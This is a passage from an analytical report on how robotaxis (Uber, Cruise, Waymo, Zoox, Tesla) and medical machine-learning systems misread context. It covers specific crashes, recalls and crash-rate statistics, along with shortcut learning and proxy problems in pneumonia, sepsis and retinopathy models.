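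| −0.25 | Something occupying the road ahead | Sent commands to brake and steer |
| 0 | An impact, at 18.6 mph | Took it for a side collision |
| +1.83 | No obstacle that made it stay put | Moved off 0.05 seconds after stopping |
| +5.8 | Wheels turning at different speeds | Began to stop |
| +8.8 | No person underneath | Came to rest after dragging her about 20 feet |

Unlike Uber's software, Cruise's labelled the pedestrian correctly and tracked her for more than half a minute. It predicted her path and the Nissan's, and checked whether either would cross the Cruise car's. But it did not compare the two predictions to check whether the Nissan would hit her. A car surrounded by 20 moving objects has 20 paths to compare with its own, but 190 pairs of objects that might collide with each other. A computer could check all those pairs, but predicting where a person would land after a collision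 is much harder. Koopman argues that this uncertainty is a reason for caution when someone is in danger in the next lane.

The Cruise car's software also lost track of the pedestrian after another car hit her. A human driver who saw that collision from a few feet away would assume that she was still nearby. The Cruise car braked only because something was in the road ahead, and Koopman describes its behaviour as consistent with "forgetting" that a pedestrian had been there.

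### The pullover that made the injury worse

After a collision, Cruise's software chose whether to stay put or pull over based on what the car had hit, where on the car the impact had been and how severe it seemed. Pulling over was meant to bring the car to a minimal risk condition away from moving traffic. Koopman suggests that public criticism of stranded robotaxis blocking streets may have encouraged such a design. He says that in this case the manoeuvre "undoubtedly" led to a severe increase in the woman's injuries. In its later *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), Cruise acknowledged only that such a response "could increase risk of injury".

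Exponent traced the decision to the software wrongly classifying the collision as a side impact. The woman was low on the ground and close to the car, whose body hid much of her from the lidar, so the software had the wrong position for her. After a frontal collision, the software would have made an emergency stop, but after a side collision it was supposed to move the car to the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not treat the car's position as a place to stop.

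Exponent says that losing the "pedestrian" label did not contribute to the pullover, since after a collision the software treated anything that was not a vehicle as a possible person. This makes the design look worse, because the car moved off even though its rules allowed for the possibility that it had just hit someone.

The car stopped because its diagnostics wrongly detected a failed wheel-speed sensor after the woman's body interfered with one wheel and made the wheels turn at different speeds. It could have continued for up to 100 feet, according to the programmer Dan Luu's notes on the law firm's report. Her legs were visible to a side camera throughout, but the software detected them briefly and did not label or track them.

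Remote staff could see and hear what had happened, but they couldn't help in time. The Cruise car connected to their centre within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over without waiting for their advice.

### How far the hit-and-run driver explains the crash

The Nissan's driver hit the woman first and fled, and the police found that driver "most at fault". Cruise said in a statement that its own car "unavoidably struck her". Cruise's account is partly right about the first impact, because the crash would not have happened without the Nissan.

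Exponent concluded that the Cruise car might have hit the pedestrian even if its software had reacted to the Nissan's collision with her. This seems to conflict with Exponent's finding that a brake command 0.78 seconds before the Cruise car hit her would have prevented the impact. The Nissan struck her 2.9 seconds before that impact, so the software had about 2.1 seconds to react. Exponent also says the car's failure to anticipate that she might enter its lane contributed to the crash.

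Exponent's argument about human drivers is more convincing. It estimates that people take two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night, so only the quickest would have braked in time. If the car is judged against a competent human driver, the first impact is a doubtful example of contextual failure. Koopman replies that some drivers would have slowed down earlier, and that Cruise's car sped up while a pedestrian was in its lane, which may have broken California law. He adds that companies advertise driverless cars as having better sensors and faster reactions than people, so they can't consistently excuse a car by comparing it with a slow human.

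The Cruise car moved off again, a clear contextual failure that the Nissan's involvement does not explain. Exponent agrees that an alert driver would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

Exponent found no hardware or software failure, so Koopman describes the shortcomings as functional insufficiencies, as defined in ISO 21448. The description fits, except for the map error, which is closer to an ordinary fault. It also fits the Tempe crash, in which the driving system reported no faults and NTSB found no contributing mechanical defect.

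### Two ways of losing a person

Uber's software lost the woman's history because it kept changing how it classified her. Better recognition of pedestrians might have prevented that crash, in Tempe. It would have done little in San Francisco before the Nissan hit the woman there, since Cruise's software had already recognised her correctly, but it then lost track of her location. In both cases the car had recorded enough to suggest that a person was in danger, but the software did not carry that information forward.

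In both crashes, a rule with a sensible purpose then made matters worse. Uber's system held back the brakes to avoid false alarms, which was safe only if the operator was watching. Cruise's system moved the car out of the lane to avoid blocking traffic, which was safe only if the software knew where the person was. Neither system checked that its condition held before applying the rule.

### What the fixes covered

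Before Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it changed its software to account for pedestrians who might cross away from a crosswalk, and to keep an object's history when its label changed. The software no longer held back the brakes, and it could brake hard to reduce the severity of a crash. Uber also kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on, put a second person back in the car, and installed a camera system that sounded a chime when the driver looked away. It cut its top test speed from 45 to 25 mph.

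Uber simulated the Tempe crash with software from September 2018. The new version recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted her path and braked in time to avoid her. Uber ran this test itself, on a scenario it already knew, so the result shows that the company had fixed this failure but is weak evidence that it had fixed others.

Some of Uber's changes cover more situations than others. The new goal helps only with people whom the software labels as pedestrians. Keeping the history helps with anything hard to identify, such as a person in a wheelchair or a loose animal. Emergency braking and an attentive operator can help even in situations the engineers did not anticipate.

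Cruise's recall was narrower, updating only the software that detects collisions and chooses what to do afterwards, in 950 driving systems. Cruise said that with the update the car would have stayed where it was. The recall did not fix the car's failure to foresee the Nissan's collision or to keep track of the victim. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reported that Cruise at first did not fully disclose the dragging to regulators. According to Luu's notes, Cruise staff privately agreed after a meeting with a regulator the next day that expecting a car to anticipate another driver's hit-and-run was an "insane hypothetical", even though the crash had involved a hit-and-run.

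Cruise estimated that without the update, a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over five million miles in total. If such collisions happen at random, the chance of at least one in five million miles is 39 per cent at the higher rate and about 5 per cent at the lower. One crash is not enough to determine the true rate, but it fits the higher rate better.

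NHTSA had been investigating more broadly whether Cruise's cars took enough care around pedestrians. It reviewed five collisions with pedestrians, and the car had tried to avoid the person in all five. NHTSA closed the investigation because the recall dealt with behaviour after a collision and Cruise had since ceased operations (*ODI Resume*, 2025). The recall did not address the original question of whether the cars were cautious enough.

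Neither company's fix would have done much to prevent the other's crash. Uber's main software changes would not have stopped Cruise's car from pulling over, because Cruise's software could already predict that someone would cross against a signal and did not delay braking for a second. Cruise's update governs what a car does after a collision, but Uber's car had not braked hard before it hit the woman in Tempe at 39 mph. Engineers who work backwards from one crash can correct the inference that failed, but the next crash may depend on a different inference.

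To address the pullover, Koopman proposes that after any detected collision, the car should wait briefly for remote assistance and not move until the position of every vulnerable person is clear, including anyone who might be underneath. The car would sometimes block a lane after a harmless bump. It would still have to detect that a collision had happened, but it would not have to identify the kind of collision correctly to respond safely, so the remedy depends less on predicting specific scenarios.

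## Which road situations do robotaxi fleets misread, and how does that fit their low crash rates?

Koopman's proposal for Cruise depends on remote helpers who answer quickly and correctly. Waymo's fleet is about four times the size Cruise's was, and its helpers have sometimes answered too late and at least once incorrectly. Waymo's cars have also driven past stopped school buses, towards flood water and into closed motorway lanes. Yet they crash far less often per mile than human drivers in the same cities.

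Robotaxi software can make errors of perception (it fails to detect something), interpretation (it detects the thing but misinterprets it) or priority (it interprets the situation correctly but gives some fact too little weight). If the car refers a question to a remote operator, that step can fail too.

### School buses

US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights because children may be crossing the road. On 22 September 2025 in Atlanta, a driverless Waymo car came out of a side street, stopped beside a bus letting children off, and then drove around the front of it. The car passed close to the children and continued past the stop arm on the bus's other side, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the notice that opened the first federal investigation. Waymo's cars were then driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA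 thought it very likely that similar incidents had happened before.

Waymo explained the cause in its recall report to NHTSA that December. Its cars had long had a rule to get out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. The new software sometimes wrongly judged that a Waymo car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus, which triggered the rule and made the car move off. The rule had not caused this behaviour before the release.

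The cars detected the bus in these cases, since they slowed or stopped for it. The error began in interpretation, when the software wrongly judged that the car was in the way. This became dangerous because the software put getting out of the way above staying put, whereas a driver must stay stopped for a flashing school bus even when blocking it. Waymo's fix reversed those priorities. That was a good choice, because the car should behave correctly even if the software makes the same misjudgement again.

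Waymo finished updating its cars on 17 November 2025. By then it knew of 12 traffic citations for illegally passing school buses, and no collisions. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then moved off while a student was crossing, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The district asked Waymo to stop operating while children travel to and from school. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, wrote to Waymo asking whether it had done so. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reported that by mid-January the district had counted 24 violations and was repeating its request.

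One of the later violations had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin met a bus picking up children on the other side of an undivided road. The car was the first vehicle to stop. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), it then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", although the bus's red lights were flashing and both its stop arms were out. The car then drove past the bus.

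The human fallback gave the wrong answer, but the design of the fallback probably deserves some of the blame. The car had stopped, so its software presumably had some evidence that the signals were on, and it let one word from a distant person override that evidence. Suppose the software was 90 per cent sure that the signals were on, and that agents answer such questions correctly 99 times in 100. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the signals are on after a "No" is

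0.9 × 0.01 / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) ≈ 0.08.

With these invented figures, a car that acted on the answer would drive past an active school bus about one time in twelve. If a second agent also had to answer "No", and the two made mistakes independently, the probability would fall to about 0.1 per cent. But two agents given the same poor picture might well make the same mistake. The car could also wait for the bus to leave, which rarely takes long.

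Five other vehicles, presumably with human drivers, passed the same bus, four of them before the Waymo car did. The software therefore behaved better than those four drivers until it received bad advice. The drivers were breaking Texas law, so their example doesn't excuse the car, but it matters when comparing robotaxis with people.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, covering 2,895 cars, to assess whether Waymo's school bus software fix was adequate. NHTSA found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo completed the update, but it keeps the total confidential. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

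The fix could have worked even if most of the incidents came after it, because the faulty software was in wide use for only about two months, from mid-September to mid-November. If there were 40 incidents in those two months and 60 in the next six months of school, the monthly rate would have halved. The fix may also have done what Waymo designed it to do while other faults, such as a wrong answer from a remote agent in Michigan, caused new violations. Engineers need to know which fault caused a violation, because a better rule about blocking buses cannot correct a remote agent's mistake.

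### The San Francisco blackout

About three weeks before the wrong answer in Austin, remote assistance failed in another way. On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but the cars sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. But the requests came faster than staff could answer them, and some cars waited so long that they added to the traffic jams. Waymo eventually paused the service and directed its cars to pull over and park.

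The cars seem to have perceived and interpreted the situation correctly, since they recognised dark signals and had a suitable rule for them. The fallback, asking staff for help, ran out of capacity. Cars normally need help at different times, so a modest staff can cope, but in a blackout hundreds of cars need it at once. If staff can answer 60 requests a minute and 70 arrive, the backlog grows by 10 a minute. After an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait ten minutes.

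Waiting cars can also create more work. Photographs of the blackout showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith suggests that poor sorting and assignment of requests could cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone, but acknowledges that this is speculation. A car fits Level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition, meaning a proper stopped state, while it waits for help. If it just pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not, Smith argues that Level 3 may be the more accurate label.

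Waymo responded by giving the cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. The cars had lacked this context, so each one sent a request about its own dark signal even though a single power cut explained them all. Fewer requests should mean fewer delays and fewer wrong answers, but also fewer chances for a person to catch a mistake by the software. After the construction-zone incidents of 2026, by contrast, Waymo gave its remote helpers more to do.

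### Flooded roads

The Waymo car that kept driving towards flood water on 20 April 2026 had detected the water, so the fault was in how it prioritised its response. Waymo's report to NHTSA covers 3,791 cars and defines the defect as a tendency to slow down but not stop for flood water on faster roads.

Slowing down is a sensible compromise for many obstacles that a car can't clearly identify. If a dark patch on the road turns out to be a pothole, a slow car will suffer less damage. But a car can't cross water that is too deep, even slowly. Waymo left the cause field of the report blank. The software may have been weighing the danger of the water against the danger of being hit from behind if the car stopped on a fast road. That would explain why the defect appeared only on such roads.

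Waymo's interim restrictions, which NHTSA describes as tighter weather limits and updated maps, did not change that decision. Such restrictions help only when someone can predict the flood. A burst water main could flood a road without warning, so the car would have to recognise the danger and stop by itself.

### Motorway construction zones

On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and entered a motorway construction zone. Five more cars did the same on 19 April. Waymo restricted motorway driving until it had improved how its cars learn of closures and respond to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted motorway driving again and recalled 3,871 cars, according to its report to NHTSA.

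Waymo wrote that the cars in Phoenix did not recognise the closure signs. The fault could be in perception or in interpretation, because the cameras may have captured signs that the software failed to interpret. In the Bay Area, the cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone, or they may have prioritised avoiding other motorway hazards over staying out of it. Waymo joined these explanations with "and/or" and did not specify how many cars each applied to.

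By 29 June Waymo had updated every affected car to recognise construction zones better and give them more weight. The cars now also slow down when they detect that they may be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures, like those in Phoenix, in advance, which relies less on the cars' own sensors.

### Zoox and Tesla

Other companies' cars have had similar trouble, though less information about them is public. On 20 June 2026, a car from Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, apparently drove into a fire scene obscured by smoke (Barmann, 2026, *Zoox Recalls Autonomous Taxis After One Drives Into Active Smoke and Fire Scene*). Zoox recalled its whole fleet, which was 105 vehicles according to Ubergizmo's *Amazon's Zoox Recalls Entire Robotaxi Fleet to Fix Smoke Detection Flaw* (2026). The smoke may have hidden the scene from the car's sensors, which would be a perception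 fault. But smoke is also a clue, and a person who saw it pouring across a street would infer a fire and expect firefighters and hoses behind it. NHTSA had recently called on the industry to improve how its cars respond in emergencies (Campbell, 2026, *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxis may be confused by smoke*).

A petition alleges that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones, but NHTSA has not yet tested the claim. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) opened the agency's evaluation of the petition, which covers an estimated 1,000 cars. The petitioner supplied three links to videos, and NHTSA listed no crashes or injuries. If the allegation is correct, the cars may be failing to account for the time of day. The lower limit in a school zone often applies only when children are arriving or leaving, so a car that uses the street's ordinary limit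 would be speeding for part of the day.

Tesla's Cybercab, a car built as a robotaxi, had eight crashes in about two months of service (Loynds, 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*). Nobody can judge that number without knowing how far the cars drove. Eight crashes in 100,000 miles would be alarming, but eight in ten million miles would be a better record than human drivers have. US rules require companies to report crashes but not mileage, and Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that volunteers its driverless miles (Axios, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates*), so the available crash rates are all Waymo's.

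### How Waymo's crash rates compare with people's

Waymo publishes a running comparison between its driverless cars and human drivers, which now extends to June 2026. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed paper by Waymo researchers, analyses an earlier part of the same record. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) provides an outside check from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers.

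| Study | Driverless miles | Crashes counted | Rate compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | Any reported injury | 82% lower |
| Waymo | The same | Serious injury or death | 95% lower |
| Kusano and colleagues | 56.7 million, to January 2025 | Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections | 96% lower (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%) |
| Teoh and colleagues | About 50 million, 2021 to 2024 | Crashes that a reasonable person would report to the police | 68% lower |
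| Teoh and colleagues | The same | Injury crashes | 81% lower |

Waymo takes its crash figures for human drivers from police reports and traffic data for the counties where it operates. It leaves out motorways and gives more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most, since city centres have more crashes per mile than suburbs. It also counts the vehicles in crashes rather than the crashes themselves. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. A robotaxi's crash rate should be compared with the rate per driver. Comparing it with the number of crashes per mile would make the robotaxi look about twice as dangerous as it is.

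Drivers in the United States fail to report about 32 per cent of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human crash rate to account for them. Without this correction, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74 per cent lower.

The figure for serious injuries is based on few crashes. Waymo's cars had about three, and human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. If serious crashes occur at random, a count of three is compatible with a long-run average between 0.6 and 8.8, so the true reduction could be between about 85 and 99 per cent.

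Robotaxi companies had to report even trivial contacts, such as a car scraping its underside on a driveway, so Teoh and colleagues read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. Of 736 crashes, 22 per cent met this standard, and 64 of those involved Waymo cars in driverless operation, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement* reports the resulting rate as 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. At the human rate, the same 50 million miles would have produced about 203 crashes, so the researchers would have had to wrongly dismiss nearly 140 crashes that were serious enough to report to account for the whole difference.

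The results vary by city. IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles and only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 per cent higher, but Waymo had driven few miles there. Waymo (2025) notes that California's police data miss many crashes that only damage property, which makes human drivers there look safer than they are. But Los Angeles is in California too, so this can't fully explain the smaller reduction in San Francisco.

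The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes two further limits of the IIHS study. Waymo's driverless cars did not use motorways in those years, while human drivers had 22 per cent of their police-reported crashes there. Including motorways in the human figures worked against Waymo if people drove more than 22 per cent of their miles on them, and in its favour if they drove less. Robotaxis also often drive with no one on board to be hurt, which lowers their injury rate but doesn't affect the 68 per cent.

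The three studies are not independent, because their periods overlap and they all use Waymo's mileage figures and crash reports. They also compare Waymo with the average driver, who is sometimes drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate the same way. Waymo's lead over them is probably smaller than its lead over the average driver, which is too large for any of these weaknesses to explain.

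### Why both can be true

The comparisons count collisions, and most of the misreadings did not result in one. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* makes this objection to the IIHS study, which does not count cases where cars pass school buses or block emergency vehicles. Waymo's comparison excludes motorways, so it would omit the construction-zone incidents even if someone had been hurt.

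A crash can also enter the statistics without any clear misreading. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl who ran out between stopped cars near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. The car was travelling at 17 mph, below the 25 mph limit, and it braked, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). A careful driver might have gone more slowly past a queue of cars outside a school in the morning, but NTSB has not yet determined the cause. The fallback after the collision worked much as Koopman recommends: the car stopped in its lane, and a remote agent called the emergency services and later gave the car directions to the kerb.

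Misreadings can be frequent without much effect on the injury rate, because harm requires several things to happen together:

injuries per mile = encounters per mile × *p*(misreading, given an encounter) × *p*(injury, given a misreading).

A robotaxi fleet could ignore school buses completely and still have a far lower injury rate than human drivers. Suppose a car meets an active school bus once in 10,000 miles, wrongly passes one in 100 of them, and injures a child in one of every 1,000 such passes. That makes one injury per billion miles, so there would be a 76 per cent chance of no such injury in Waymo's 271.3 million miles. If Waymo's cars passed every bus they met, their injury rate would rise from 0.67 to about 0.77 per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers.

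If injuries caused by passing stopped school buses are as rare as the invented figures imply, the deaths and serious injuries that Waymo prevents elsewhere far outweigh them. But the probability of injury after a misreading is the least certain of the three factors, and the people at risk are children who rely on drivers to stop.

Waymo's 12 citations came within about seven weeks, while its cars were driving some two million miles a week. That is about 0.8 citations per million miles, slightly more than the rate of injury crashes. The actual rate of violations was higher, because the police and school cameras will have missed some.

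Waymo's advantage also comes mostly from ordinary driving. At intersections, its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, while human drivers would have had 404. That difference accounts for almost half of the 841 injury crashes Waymo estimates its cars avoided. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91 per cent less often than people did. Software that never looks away from the road has an obvious advantage in these situations, which arise on nearly every trip. Attention isn't enough to understand a closed ramp or a flooded lane, but such scenes account for few of the miles in the average.

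Mistakes in a fleet also come in clusters. Human drivers usually misread closed lanes independently of one another, but Waymo's cars run the same software, and seven of them entered closed lanes in the Bay Area on one day. A software update can correct a mistake in thousands of cars within weeks, but it can also spread a new one just as widely, as the August 2025 release did. Total mileage therefore overstates the evidence about the current version, because it includes miles driven with earlier software.

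To compare robotaxis with human drivers at school buses, researchers would need to know how many active buses each group met and what share of them it passed. Before it decided on the December recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses, but the company did not include those rates in its report to NHTSA.

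## How has missing context misled systems in medicine and school security?

Researchers often know how many patients had a disease and how many of them a medical system missed, the kind of figures that are missing for school buses. Those figures reveal three separate faults. The training data may be wrong for the place where people use the system. The system may predict a proxy that doesn't match what its users need to know. Or it may predict accurately what it was built to predict but fit badly into its users' work, for example by giving alerts that they misread. More varied training data can help with the first fault, but it won't fix the other two.

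### X-rays that revealed the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, measured the effect of a neural network recognising the hospital instead of the disease. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital and a patient-care network in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34.2 per cent of the images had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2 per cent at the NIH and 1.0 per cent in Indiana.

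The usual score for such models is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen sick patient above a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A network trained on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH scored 0.931 on new images from those two places, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

A rule that ignored the images and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient scored 0.861 on the joint test. The network could easily have used this shortcut, because a second network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9 per cent of images from the two. A metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture was one clue, but most other parts of the image could also be used to identify the hospital. Even within Mount Sinai, a network could always distinguish the emergency department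 from the wards, which used scanners from a different maker.

Much of the network's 0.931 on the joint test came from telling Mount Sinai's images apart from the NIH's, so that score overstated its skill. It scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone. Its 0.815 in Indiana means it ranked patients there about as well as it ranked patients within either of the hospitals it was trained on.

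A further experiment suggests that the shortcut can also make a network worse at reading X-rays. Zech and colleagues drew 10,000 patients from each of the two hospitals and varied only how the pneumonia cases were split between them. When both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the network scored 0.739 on the joint test and 0.732 in Indiana. When nearly all the cases came from Mount Sinai, it scored 0.899 on the joint test but 0.641 in Indiana. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia images, so the size of the drop there is uncertain.

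The networks had no information about why Mount Sinai's pneumonia rate was high, and the reasons were irrelevant to diagnosing patients in Indiana. Most of the hospital's X-rays came from portable scanners, which staff used for patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. Its labelling software also counted a case as positive whenever a radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

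The study only simulated screening, so there was no product to correct. Zech and colleagues recommended testing such networks at a variety of outside hospitals. But a model's performance can also drop within a single hospital. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) reports that a model for detecting covid-19 in X-rays scored 0.76 on one set of patients and 0.67 on another set from the same institution, collected over a partly later period.

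### Patients who survived because of their treatment

Some shortcuts work at every hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, which is visible on an X-ray, so a network could learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse. As Zech and colleagues point out, such a network might miss a collapsed lung in emergency department patients who don't have a tube yet. Testing it at more hospitals might not expose the problem, because doctors use chest tubes everywhere.

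In the mid-1990s, an American project tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts that one of the project's programs, which learned readable if-then rules, produced a rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern in the data was real, but treatment caused it. Doctors usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

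Invented figures show why the rule was dangerous. Suppose that 95 per cent of the patients with asthma went to intensive care, where 5 per cent died, and that 30 per cent of those treated at home died. The overall death rate for patients with asthma would be

0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.0625,

or about 6 per cent. In the data that Caruana and colleagues used, 10.86 per cent of all patients died, so asthma would look like a protection. A hospital that relied on the model might send home people who had a 30 per cent chance of dying there.

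This is mainly a proxy fault. The records of who died were accurate, but they measured the risk of dying with the usual treatment, and doctors needed to know the risk without it. In slides for a later talk, *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) calls a similar model good for health insurers but says it needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatments. The model predicts what will happen to patients who get the usual care, which is what an insurer wants to know.

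The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one data set they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each fact about a patient a weight. The researchers assumed that the networks had also learned the asthma pattern, and they knew ways to remove it. But they decided against using the networks on patients because nobody could inspect them for other patterns like it. The project went ahead with logistic regression, in which the researchers could change the weight for asthma.

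### How a readable model exposed the pattern

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's data sets, with 14,199 patients and 46 facts about each. They used a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate contribution from each fact:

score = baseline + *f*₁(age) + *f*₂(asthma) + *f*₃(heart rate) + …

Their version also included ten terms for pairs of facts, such as age and cancer. The probability of death is 1 / (1 + e^(−score)). Because the contributions are simply added, a doctor can check a graph of each one separately.

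The graph for asthma wrongly showed it lowering the risk, as the old rule had. An expert can set that term to zero or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk, without changing the rest of the model. For example, if the baseline risk is 10 per cent, an asthma term of −0.5 lowers it to about 6 per cent, while a term of +0.5 raises it to about 15 per cent.

In the graphs, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk, perhaps because those patients too got earlier or more aggressive care. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, nobody had noticed the chest pain pattern before because the rule-based system of the 1990s had learned no rule about it. The researchers were therefore right to be cautious about the unreadable networks.

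The additive model was readable with little or no loss of accuracy. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, a more complex method that is hard to read. But the repair depends on a doctor recognising that a graph is wrong, which is easier for asthma than for conditions that doctors understand less well. Developers also can't tell from the data how far to raise the corrected term, because few patients with asthma went without intensive care. The repair may even lower the model's test score, since the asthma patients in the test set got the same special treatment, so developers who pick the model with the highest score could leave the dangerous pattern in.

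### Sepsis alerts

A bad proxy also weakened a model that hundreds of US hospitals installed. Epic Systems, a maker of electronic health records, released it in 2018 to warn staff about patients who might be developing sepsis. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives.

In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published an outside test of Epic's sepsis prediction model, covering 38,455 hospital stays. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, and the model missed 1,709 of these, or 67 per cent, according to the NHLBI, the US institute for heart, lung and blood research. It also raised alerts for 18 per cent of all stays, roughly 6,900, or about eight for each of the 843 cases it caught. Its AUC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own fact sheet, according to *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*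 in Becker's Hospital Review.

Part of the gap came from how each side defined sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes, a definition he called "imprecise" and not clinically meaningful. The model also used antibiotics as an input. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so a model can appear accurate by detecting their suspicion, but its warning then comes too late to be much use. The Michigan researchers therefore excluded the model's scores from after a clinician had intervened.

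Epic released a second version in 2022. It learns from a clinical definition of sepsis, based on failing organs and a suspected infection, and hospitals can tune it on their own past patients. These changes address both the proxy and the data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems. The new version had a higher AUC at every site, ranging from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. Epic also switched to a more flexible type of model, and all four systems had tuned the new version, so the study can't show which change helped most.

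The new version still raises many false alarms. When each hospital set the alert threshold to catch 60 per cent of cases, only 13 to 26 per cent of flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold ranged from a score of 14 in Michigan to 37 at Emory in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many more cases or overwhelm its staff with alerts.

The 60 per cent figure also excludes some patients. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, and at Michigan 30 per cent of sepsis cases began in that period. If these count as missed, the model caught about 42 per cent of Michigan's cases. A hospital might be able to shorten that period by running blood tests faster, without changing the model.

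The better definition is still a proxy. It counts a patient as having a suspected infection only if staff take cultures and give antibiotics, and the new model's alerts could prompt them to do both. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may inflate the model's measured accuracy, although the rate of sepsis did not change much after the switch. They did not test whether the model saves lives. In August 2025, 95 health care organisations were using the new version and more than 100 were still using the old one.

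### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, eye damage that can lead to blindness, was accurate in the laboratory. Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures away, and a result could take ten weeks, while Google's system could give one in ten minutes.

*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) reports on eight months of observing and interviewing nurses in 11 Thai clinics that used the system. Its designers had made it reject poor photographs to avoid wrong results. But nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of their pictures, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*.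 Those patients had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even if the nurse could see no sign of disease. Slow internet also delayed uploads, and one nurse said her clinic had screened only ten patients in two hours.

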